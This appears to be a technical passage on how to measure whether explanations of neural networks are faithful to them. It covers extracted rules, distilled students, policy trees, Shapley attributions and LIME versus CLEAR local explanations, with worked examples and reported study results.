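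When the student produces a score as well as a decision, another option is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the student gives a higher score to a random input that the teacher accepts than to a random input that the teacher rejects. A student that gives every input the same score gets 0.5, however rarely the teacher accepts. But if the teacher accepts very few inputs, the result depends heavily on those few and can change a lot from sample to sample.

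### The number of inputs tested

A perfect score on a sample of the possible inputs still leaves room for some disagreement.

Suppose the student and the teacher disagree on 1 percent of inputs. The probability that 300 independent random inputs contain no disagreement is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 percent. Finding no disagreement in 300 inputs therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most about 1 percent. In general, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of inputs, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 inputs. TREPAN's stopping test uses the same calculation with a limit of 5 percent.

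If the explanation and the network disagree on some inputs, the margin of error is roughly twice the square root of F × (1 − F)/n, where F is the measured fidelity and n the number of inputs. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks that classify images. Their test sets had 200 photographs of faces but only 80 chest X-rays for detecting fluid around the lungs. At 90 percent fidelity, the margin for a single test is about 4 points either way with 200 images and nearly 7 with 80. A three-point difference between two extraction methods tested on 80 images would therefore be little evidence that one is more faithful.

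These margins apply only to inputs that played no part in building or choosing the student. A large enough tree can match the network on every example used to grow it and still match it poorly on others. The same problem arises from extracting 20 trees, testing them all on the same inputs and reporting the best score. Balagopalan and colleagues avoid it by dividing each data set into four parts: 50 percent for training the teacher, 30 percent for training the student, 10 percent for adjusting the student's settings and 10 percent for the final test.

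A larger sample makes the estimate more precise for the set it is drawn from. But even a million records would not distinguish the three loan rules if income and job coincided in every record.

### Labels and probabilities

Many networks output a probability, which a threshold turns into a decision. Suppose the teacher gives an applicant a 51 percent probability of approval, and the threshold is 50 percent. A student that gives 99 percent agrees with the teacher's decision, while one that gives 49 percent disagrees, even though its probability is much closer to the teacher's.

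Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, therefore report two measures. One is the share of inputs for which both models have the same most likely label. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities. For one input, it is the sum over the possible labels of

p × log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for the label and q is the student's. The result is 0 if all the probabilities are equal, and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.57 for the student that gives 99 percent and 0.0008 for the student that gives 49 percent. The two measures thus rank the students in opposite order.

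The divergence is hard to apply to a plain list of rules, which gives one label and no probability. Treating that label as 100 percent certain makes the divergence infinite whenever the teacher gives any other label a nonzero probability. A decision tree can avoid this by giving, at each leaf, the average of the teacher's probabilities for the inputs that reach that leaf.

If a lender uses a model only to approve or reject loans, the share of matching labels is the more relevant measure of fidelity. But if the lender also uses the predicted probability to set the interest rate, two models that always agree on approval can still give the same person very different rates.

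### Differences between groups

An explanation can have an average fidelity of 95 percent but only 60 percent for a tenth of the applicants, if its fidelity for the rest is about 99 percent. Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such differences in four data sets, whose outcomes were high income, passing the bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. They compared the two sexes in the income and intensive care data, five racial groups in the bar exam data and two racial groups in the reoffending data.

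For each data set, they trained two teacher models, a neural network and a logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features. They then fitted two types of global student model, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. One of their measures is the average fidelity minus the fidelity for the group where it is lowest.

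The largest gaps by far were with the neural network for the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 13.5 points below average with the additive model and 11.5 points below with the tree. LIME, a method that explains single decisions, had a gap of 21.4 points on the same data. On the other three data sets, no global student's fidelity was more than 1.5 points below its average for any group.

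Comparing a group's fidelity with the average can understate the gap between groups, because a large group dominates the average. For the tree that explains the logistic regression on the income data, fidelity for one sex is 1.5 points below the average but 4.5 points below the other sex. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so checking only minorities would miss some gaps. Fitting the trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not reliably help.

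A student that matches its teacher less closely for one group than for another can misrepresent whether the teacher treats the groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the student's gap in approval rates between two groups, minus the teacher's gap, equals the difference between the groups in the student's mean signed error.

Suppose a network approves 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The student wrongly refuses 10 percent of group A, wrongly approves 10 percent of group B, and otherwise matches the network. It therefore approves 40 percent of each group, so the 20-point gap disappears even though fidelity is 90 percent in both groups. The signed errors are −10 points for A and +10 for B, and their difference, −20, equals the change in the gap. Anyone using the student to check for discrimination therefore needs to know the direction of the errors in each group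 as well as the share of matches.

Whether a fidelity gap between groups has narrowed can also depend on the measure. After Balagopalan and colleagues trained a fairer network on the bar exam data, the tree's average gap in the share of decisions matching the network's fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

Unequal explanations have since become a research topic of their own. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that equal treatment in the explanations is necessary but not enough, because groups can still differ in how well they can understand an explanation and act on it. Equal fidelity would not remove that difference.

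### Why similar accuracy is not enough

Some studies infer that extracted rules have high fidelity because they are right about as often as the network. This inference can fail, as the voting rule that Alexander and Mozer extracted showed. For any two models, the limits on fidelity are easy to calculate from their accuracies.

Call the error rates e1 and e2. If the two models never err on the same input, they are both right on 1 − e1 − e2 of the inputs, and otherwise on more. They agree whenever both are right, so this is the lowest possible agreement. If their error rates differ, then on at least |e1 − e2| of the inputs one model is right and the other is wrong, and they disagree. The agreement therefore lies between

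1 − e1 − e2 and 1 − |e1 − e2|

and this holds for any number of classes. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time may agree on anything from 80 to 100 percent of inputs.

xDNN(ASP) (Trieu and Son, January 2026) is a recent example. Like DeepRED, it works backwards through the hidden layers with a tree learner. It keeps the rules for the separate layers as a logic program instead of merging them, and a solver runs the program to find the output for a given input.

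The first test used 1,000 artificial examples, each with ten features between 0 and 1. The first two features are rounded to 0 or 1, and the class is 1 if exactly one of them becomes 1. The other eight don't affect the class. With the best settings, the network classified 96.3 percent of test examples correctly and the rules 94 percent.

Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing these two accuracies. They plot one against the other and take points near the diagonal as a sign of high fidelity. Faithful rules would be near the diagonal, but unfaithful ones can be there too. With these accuracies, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, they would still agree on 90.7 percent.

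In a harder version of the problem, where the class depends on three features, the network was 91.9 percent accurate and the rules 83.4 percent, so the two could agree on anywhere from 75.3 to 91.5 percent of cases. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 78 percent.

The true figures may well be near the top of these ranges. Both models probably make most of their mistakes when a feature is close to 0.5, where rounding changes the answer, so they should make many of the same mistakes. But Trieu and Son ran the rules and the network on the same examples, so they could have found the exact figures without another experiment by counting how often the two agreed.

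In a test by Ngan and colleagues, a network that classifies faces as male or female was right for 93.0 percent of images, and the rules extracted from it were right for 87.3 percent. With these accuracies, the network and the rules could have agreed on between 80.3 and 94.3 percent of images. The measured agreement, or fidelity, was 91.1 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 82 percent, so the rules clearly capture something about this network beyond the correct answers. But the rules' conditions refer to the activity of hidden units, so the network's lower layers have to process an image before anyone can apply the rules.

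When there are only two classes, we can use the three percentages to calculate how many of the network's mistakes the rules reproduce. If the network's error rate is e1, the rules' error rate is e2, and the two disagree on a fraction d of the inputs, then both are wrong on (e1 + e2 − d)/2 of the inputs. For the faces this is (7.0 + 12.7 − 8.9)/2, or 5.4 percent. The network is wrong on 7 percent, so the rules repeat roughly three quarters of its mistakes. By the same calculation, TREPAN's tree repeats about 40 percent of the network's mistakes on the promoter data.

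### Students that could match their teacher but don't

A decision tree with 15 questions may be too small to match a large network. Stanton and colleagues tested whether fidelity is high when the student can be as complex as the teacher. They used knowledge distillation, in which a neural network learns from the outputs of another network, or of a group of networks (an ensemble) whose predictions are averaged. Distillation is usually used to make a smaller or faster model rather than a readable one.

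In the easiest test, the teacher and student were small networks of identical design that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher was trained on only 200 images and classified about 85 percent of images correctly. After training on the teacher's outputs for a much larger set of images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99 percent of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

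Distillation worked much less well with ResNet-56, a deeper network, on photographs from 100 classes. The student again had the same design as the teacher, but they agreed on less than 80 percent of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the training data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement reached 86 percent with the best of many ways of varying the training images.

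Stanton and colleagues found that the main reason was that the students did not match the teacher even on the images they were trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of these images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83 percent after 5,000. Larger students did hardly any better, and more varied training images helped only a little. Results were similar with other network designs, a larger image collection and a text task.

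A perfect student was possible, since a copy of the teacher's weights would have matched the teacher on every input. Stanton and colleagues therefore started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly, but when they made up three eighths, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. So the student could match the teacher, but ordinary training from a random start did not find the right weights.

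Tree learners search differently, so this obstacle may not affect them. But the result shows that a student can still be unfaithful even if it is large enough and learns from the teacher's outputs.

Accurate models tend to agree because they are often right on the same inputs, even if none was trained to imitate another. By the limits above, a model with 75 percent accuracy agrees with one that has 95 percent accuracy on at least 70 percent of inputs, while a model with 55 percent accuracy agrees with it on at most 60 percent. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues also trained a second student in the same way on the outputs of a different, independently trained teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the student that had learned from the first teacher, and in those cases most of the agreement came from what good models of the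 data have in common. The same comparison would be useful for rule extraction.

One way to test whether extracted rules describe a particular network is to extract a second set from another network trained on the same task. If both sets agree with the first network about equally often, the first set's high fidelity is weak evidence that it describes anything specific to that network.

### How studies report fidelity

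Reviews have kept the distinction between fidelity and accuracy that Andrews and colleagues drew in 1995. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers describing 81 methods. Besides fidelity and accuracy, it lists completeness, defined as the share of input examples that the rules cover.

Fidelity also depends on how a study treats inputs that no rule covers. The single rule "income and job → approve" scores 75 percent if refusal is the default for uncovered applicants, 100 percent if only covered applicants count, and 25 percent if every uncovered applicant counts as a mismatch. All three conventions are defensible, but figures calculated under different conventions are not comparable.

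Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods vary widely, and they recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy. They suggest that organisations that must document their systems under the EU's AI Act store fidelity and coverage with the model and data versions, a fingerprint of the data set, the extraction date and the scope of the explanation. An auditor could then repeat the measurement on the same network and inputs, and would know when a change to either had made the old figure obsolete.

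## Explaining the network and explaining the data

On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree gave the true answer more often than it gave the network's answer. This is useful if the tree will be used to classify DNA, but a drawback if it is meant to show how the network does so. Zhou met the same problem with rules that he and two colleagues had extracted from an ensemble of networks. One setting of their algorithm produced rules with high fidelity but only moderate accuracy, and another produced rules with high accuracy but only moderate fidelity. In 2004 he concluded that the better setting depends on what the rules are for.

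### Copying or correcting the network's errors

Zhou's argument needs only one test case that the network gets wrong. If the rules give the network's answer, they lose accuracy, and if they give the true answer, they lose fidelity. (With more than two classes, they can also give a third answer and lose both.) The two measures conflict only on cases that the network gets wrong, so the network's error rate limits how far they have to diverge. If rules score perfectly on one measure, their score on the other equals the network's accuracy.

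Suppose a teacher answers yes or no and is right on 90 of 100 cases. Student A copies all the teacher's answers. Student B corrects all ten errors but makes four errors on other cases. Student C copies the ten errors and makes 14 more on other cases.

| Student | Accuracy | Fidelity | Teacher's errors copied | Errors of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| B | 96% | 86% | 0 | 4 |
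| C | 76% | 86% | 10 | 14 |

B is the best predictor, but an auditor who reads its rules to find the teacher's errors will find none of the ten, and will find four that the teacher doesn't make. C has the same fidelity as B and predicts much worse, yet its rules reproduce all ten errors. Overall fidelity doesn't distinguish B from C, which is a reason to report fidelity separately for the cases that the teacher gets wrong, as Lal and Mithal did for NN2Rules.

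B can still help an auditor who runs it alongside the teacher. The two disagree on 14 cases, and the teacher is wrong on ten of them, so checking the disagreements would uncover every error. But B's rules would not explain how the teacher produced its wrong answers.

Zhou distinguishes two goals that researchers had been pursuing under one name. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the goal is an accurate, readable model, and the network is a means of getting one. In "rule extraction for neural networks", the goal is to understand a particular network. Of the four criteria from 1995, he drops fidelity for the first goal and accuracy for the second, and keeps consistency and comprehensibility for both.

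Zhou even considers it undesirable for rules to be more accurate than the network they are meant to explain, because such rules can't show how the network works. This is too strong if the difference is small. Rules half a point more accurate than a network can agree with it on as many as 99.5 percent of cases, but no more, so a large gain in accuracy always means a large loss of fidelity.

### Rules that replace the network

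Zhou thought the main goal of extracting rules was to get an accurate, readable model. If the rules are readable and predict at least as well as the network, there is little reason to keep the network. A lender who switches to the rules no longer needs them to match the network. Copying its errors would only mean refusing people who would have repaid, or lending to people who would not.

The network can still be useful for training the rules. It can label new inputs, as it does for TREPAN, and its probabilities can show which cases are borderline. It may also correct some mistakes in the data. If a few records wrongly list patients with clear signs of a disease as healthy, a network trained on many similar patients will probably still give the usual diagnosis, so the rules are fitted to cleaner labels.

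Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) provide some evidence for this in *NeuroRule*. They trained small networks on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, then evolved rules to imitate the networks. Their program keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and randomly alters them over 200 generations, and favours those that most often match the network's output. For comparison, they used the same program to evolve rules that match the true diagnoses.

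Kodavanti and colleagues trained the networks on patients whose measurements were all in the middle of the range, then tested the networks and the rules on other such patients and on patients with extreme values. They repeated this with 80, 90 and 95 percent of the data in the middle group. Rules that imitate the network were more accurate than rules trained on the true diagnoses in 15 of the 18 comparisons, though never by more than 3 points.

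The rules were less accurate than the network in eight of the nine comparisons on middle-range patients, but more accurate in seven of the nine on patients with extreme values. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs when the middle group contained 80 percent of the data. For the last column, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved the rules using random inputs that the network had labelled, without any patient records.

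| Data set | Patients tested | Network | Rules | Rules from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Middle range | 100.0% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| Breast cancer | Extreme values | 75.9% | 90.9% | 86.7% |
| Heart disease | Middle range | 88.8% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Heart disease | Extreme values | 77.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| Diabetes | Middle range | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Diabetes | Extreme values | 69.2% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

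These results are useful to a clinic that wants a readable replacement for the network, especially if it sees many patients with unusual measurements. The rules suit this purpose better when the program also rewards short rule sets. For breast cancer, this reduced the rules from an average of 38.6 conditions to 1.5 and slightly raised their accuracy on the extreme cases, to 92.5 percent.

The same results also show that the rules can be a poor explanation of the network. On the extreme breast cancer cases, the network is wrong 24.1 percent of the time and the longer rules 9.1 percent. The two therefore disagree on at least 15 percent of these cases, and the rules are right on at least 62 percent of the cases the network gets wrong. A doctor who kept using the network and consulted the rules to understand it would be misled about many of the patients it misdiagnoses.

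Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that their method makes black-box networks explainable. But their tables compare the rules' diagnoses only with the true ones. Their program uses agreement with the network, labelled "accuracy", to select rules. Reporting that agreement for the test patients would have shown how well the rules describe the network.

The experiment with random inputs illustrates Zhou's dilemma. The rules were less accurate than those evolved with patient data in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where training data were sparse, and that the rules now follow it more closely there. They regard the network's errors there as noise that distorts the rules, but for someone investigating the network, reproducing those errors would be a success. The low accuracy doesn't establish that the rules reproduce them, because rules that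 matched neither the network nor the truth would also be inaccurate.

### Students that act

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applies Zhou's distinction to agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. Usually there is no list of correct actions to compare an agent's choices with, so researchers measure its performance by the total reward it collects. A program that drives a car, for instance, might be rewarded for making progress without crashing.

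Fidelity also becomes more complicated because a student's actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a network keeps a car near the middle of the lane, and a decision tree chooses the same action in 99.9 percent of the situations that arise when the network is driving. On a journey with 1,000 decisions, the tree has about a 63 percent chance of choosing a different action at least once, if its errors are independent. One wrong turn may take the car close to the kerb. If the network never drove there, the tree had no examples of that situation, and its next action may be worse. This change in the situations a model faces is called covariate shift.

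Bewley therefore distinguishes several measures:

- Fidelity in the situations that the teacher meets indicates how well the student predicts the teacher's behaviour in normal use.
- Fidelity in the situations that the student meets indicates whether it still acts as the teacher would after its own mistakes.
- Fidelity in selected situations, such as those just before a possible crash, can answer a specific question about the teacher.
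- The student's total reward indicates how well it would do the job itself.

A student can score very differently on these measures. In driving experiments that Bewley and colleagues published in 2020, the largest trees were right on more than 99.9 percent of unseen test cases taken from the original driver, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Coppens and colleagues (2019) trained trees to imitate a network that plays a Mario game. The trees' reward levelled off about 30 percent below the network's, and doubling the tree's size from there brought no improvement. A tree can earn a low reward and still describe its teacher well in the situations the teacher encounters. It can also match the teacher's reward while behaving differently, just as two drivers can pass an obstacle on different sides and both arrive safely.

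If the student took each action in each situation exactly as often as the teacher does, the two would have the same policy, and hence the same reward and perfect fidelity. But a tree small enough to read will rarely match the teacher exactly, and Bewley notes that a closer match in these frequencies need not improve either fidelity or reward.

Bewley also questions a study in which Bastani and colleagues (2018) trained a tree on situations that the tree itself had reached, which increased its reward. They then analysed the tree to prove that the original network was stable and robust. Proofs about the tree matter if the tree will be used for control, but if the network stays in control, they are relevant only to the extent that the tree matches the network in the situations the network meets.

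Like Zhou, Bewley sees no coherent compromise between the two goals. He calls it "an actively bad result" if a student meant to explain an agent generalises better than the agent, because this may hide the agent's limitations. But a team with both goals can extract two students from the same network, one to replace it and one to investigate it.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

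The conflicts between accuracy and fidelity described so far come from the network's errors, but a student can also be wrong about a network that makes no errors on the available data. In the lender's records described earlier, having an income and having a job always coincide. If only people with both repay, one network might learn to use income and another to use the job, and both would be right about every record. The statement "applicants with an income repay" is true of the records, but it doesn't show whether a given network uses income or the job.

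D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic in which early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 and an infectious period of 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, as do a transmission rate of 0.7 and a period of 2 days. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second.

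The same thing happens with models that predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so model builders group them and use one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models with different variants chosen from the groups. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large medical database. Their performance varied far more on non-British participants, and a model's performance on the British group poorly predicted its performance on the non-British group.

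Neural networks can differ in this way even if nobody deliberately gives them different features. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same design on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, among other things. Each classified about 75.9 percent of the test images correctly, but on average two of the networks disagreed on 16 percent of the images. On ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51 percent. A perfect description of one network would therefore have an average fidelity to another of about 84 percent on the test images and only 49 percent on ObjectNet.

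In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, again varying only the random seeds. Each version answered between 96.0 and 96.5 percent of the test cases correctly. The researchers then gave the models sentences that mentioned someone identified by profession and another person, and whose wording settled which of the two "he" or "she" referred to. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed a model's answer, and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models and was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

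Knowing the training data and the accuracy is not enough to tell how much one of these models relies on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating such test results as statements about one trained model, not about its design or training method. An explanation likewise applies to one trained model, and may no longer be correct after someone retrains the network on the same data.

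The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied it in groups of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data, or which units the training procedure randomly switched off. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, these networks gave conflicting labels to up to about half of the test images. This figure isn't comparable with D'Amour and colleagues' 16 percent for pairs, because here an image counts as conflicting if even one network labels it differently.

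Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave the same answer to the same input. They used four attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributes to an output, and measured how much the highest-scoring features overlapped. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the networks had started from different weights. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Apicella and colleagues caution that different scores do not prove that the networks work differently inside, and attribution methods can also disagree about a single network.

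If many models are equally good, a company can choose the one with the most convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability" and proposes a score for it, equal to 1 minus the largest share of near-best models that have the same feature among their most important. If income is in the top three features for seven of ten such models, more than any other feature, the score is 0.3. A score of 0 does not rule out the risk, because all ten models could have income in their top three while only some rely on postcode.

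One common response is to calculate a feature's importance in each of the near-best models and report the range. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes this approach and notes that the usual importance scores hold only for the model they were calculated from. The range helps a researcher who wants to know what repayment depends on, since a feature that every good model needs probably carries information that other features lack. But someone refused a loan by a particular network needs the score for that network, even if it is an outlier. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should show how equally good models differ, which also helps people choose between them.

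### Credit for features that a model does not use

Attribution methods involve the same choice between the model and the data. Many use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payoff among players according to how much each adds when they join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. For a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point out that each game has a unique Shapley value, but there are several ways to turn a model into a game.

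The main difficulty is what to assume about the features that haven't been added yet. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The interventional version fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that occur with the known ones in the data.

Suppose half of all applicants have both an income and a job, and the other half have neither. A model outputs 1 for anyone with a job and 0 for everyone else, and never uses income. The average output is 0.5 and the output for an applicant with both is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

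| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output with only income known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output with only the job known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for income | 0 | 0.25 |
| Credit for the job | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the observational version, knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first gets all the credit, and each gets half on average. Chen and colleagues describe this version as true to the data and the interventional one as true to the model. The two versions give the same result if the features are independent.

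Chen and colleagues show the difference with a model that predicts who will die within five years, based on health survey data for 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The interventional version gives body mass index no credit, while the observational version gives it some because the index correlates with features that the model uses.

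A drawback of the interventional version is that, in the loan example, it has to run the model on applicants with a job but no income, who do not appear in the data. TREPAN's random queries have the same problem.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set up to ten of each applicant's features to their averages, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the interventional values. This was almost inevitable because the model was a logistic regression, in which setting a feature to its average changes the log odds of default by exactly that feature's interventional value. The example still shows why an applicant would want these values, since changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change its decision.

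For their other example, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a group of correlated genes and leave out the rest. If it selects the wrong one, the interventional version gives no credit to the gene that matters. The observational version spreads the credit across the group, and its ranking contained more of the 40 genes.

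Chen and colleagues also got this benefit by fitting an elastic net, a model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes. Its interventional values recovered more of the 40 genes than the lasso's did. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours. Switching models is an option for a biologist looking for genes, but not for someone who has to explain a bank's existing model.

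Both versions can be useful in checks for discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them on four prediction tasks that use US census data. Suppose a lender's model leaves out sex but uses features that correlate with it. The observational version can give sex some credit, which would alert an auditor to the connection. The interventional version would give it none, which is correct but doesn't rule out indirect discrimination.

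## Fidelity of explanations of single decisions

Shapley values, like many other recent methods, explain one output at a time. An applicant refused by a network wants to know why, and a network too large to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to that applicant's. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the most widely used of these methods. They require an explanation to be locally faithful, meaning that it must match the model's behaviour near the input.

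Local fidelity is agreement with the teacher in a neighbourhood of one input, so a score means little unless the neighbourhood is stated. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term that can refer to distance between feature values, all images of a certain class, or any other kind of closeness that suits the application or the user.

The choice matters because a simple explanation can't be right everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that any linear explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood of the input, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. By the definition of d, the explanation must have an error of at least d at some input, and a neighbourhood that stretches from the explained input to that one will include it.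 The same argument works for other types of simple model.

Ribeiro and colleagues remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true only if global fidelity is perfect, because an explanation with high average fidelity can still have poor fidelity around one applicant, just as it can for a group.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME goes through four steps:

1. Perturb the input. LIME generates several thousand variants, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image.
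2. Query the teacher. For each variant z, LIME records the teacher's probability f(z) for the class in question.
3. Weight the variants by closeness. A variant at distance D from the input gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at twice that distance.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME selects a limited number of features, such as ten, and finds the linear model g with the smallest weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))².

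The coefficients of g are the explanation. A positive coefficient means that raising the feature raises the probability, at least near this input.

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) points out that, for tables of numbers, LIME draws its variants from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole data set, whatever the input, so only the weights make the explanation local.

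### A close fit with a misplaced boundary

Suppose a network monitors a machine. Its inputs, t and p, are the amounts by which temperature and pressure differ from normal. Its output is (t² + p²)/50, capped at 1, and it raises an alarm if the output is at least 0.5. The decision boundary is then a circle of radius 5 around the normal state.

Someone wants to know why there is no alarm at t = 3 and p = 1. LIME would use thousands of variants, but the input and four variants at a distance of 1 are enough to show the calculation. With a kernel width of 1.2, each variant has a weight of about 0.5.

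| t | p | Weight | Network's output | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.173 |

The best-fitting linear model is 0.12t + 0.04p − 0.187. It gives the right decision (no alarm) for all five inputs, and its output is never off by more than 0.014. A common summary of such a fit is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. Here the weighted R² is 0.98.

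The linear model nevertheless puts the boundary in the wrong place. If only the temperature changes, the network raises the alarm at t = 4.9, an increase of 1.9, but the linear model needs an increase of 2.4. If only the pressure changes, the network raises the alarm at p = 4, an increase of 3, but the linear model needs an increase of 7.2. An operator who trusted the explanation would expect no alarm at t = 3 and p = 6, where the linear model's output is 0.41 and the network's is 0.90.

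A narrower kernel would make this worse. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the linear model's slope approaches the network's slope at the input, and the predicted increases grow to 2.5 for temperature and 7.5 for pressure. Measuring the share of matching decisions would not reveal the problem either. The circle is more than 1.8 away from the input, so even a rule that never raises the alarm would match all of the network's decisions within that distance.

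### Testing the change that flips a decision

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, test for the error in this example. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation of a refused loan should therefore show correctly how much more income would have led to approval.

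Their method, CLEAR (counterfactual local explanations via regression), takes each feature and changes it from its input value in small steps, holding the others constant, until the teacher's decision flips. This gives the actual change needed. CLEAR then fits a regression around the input and uses it to predict this change. The fidelity error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual changes.

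To fit the regression, CLEAR generates 50,000 artificial inputs, labels them with the teacher and keeps about 200 near the input, chosen to represent both sides of the decision boundary well. The neighbourhood therefore extends from the input to just beyond the boundary. The regression has to match the teacher's output at the input itself, and may include squares and products of features. With squared terms, the regression could reproduce the circular boundary of the alarm network exactly.

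In one of White and d'Avila Garcez's examples, a network gives a patient a 69 percent probability of diabetes. Lowering the glucose value by 0.557 brings the probability down to 50 percent. The regression predicts that a reduction of 0.512 would be enough, so the fidelity error is 0.045.

An explanation's prediction counts as faithful if its error is below a tolerance, which White and d'Avila Garcez set at 0.25 for their main results. The features appear to be standardised, which would make this a quarter of a standard deviation. The fidelity score is the share of predictions that pass, excluding changes that would take a feature beyond the range of the training data. For another patient, the errors were 0.37 for glucose, 0.17 for body mass index and 0.18 for age, so two of the three predictions passed. Both errors in the alarm example (0.5 and 4.2) would fail.

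White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME on five data sets. The teacher was a support vector machine for the iris data and a neural network for the others. They explained 100 test cases from each data set and repeated the experiment 20 times with new artificial inputs. The last column of the table shows the results when CLEAR added the actual flip points to its regression data and gave them ten times the normal weight.

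| Data set | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with flip points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The average is 20 percent for LIME and 62 percent for CLEAR without the flip points. The last column is less informative, because the regression was trained on the same points that determine the score. Even so, nearly half of the predictions for credit default failed.

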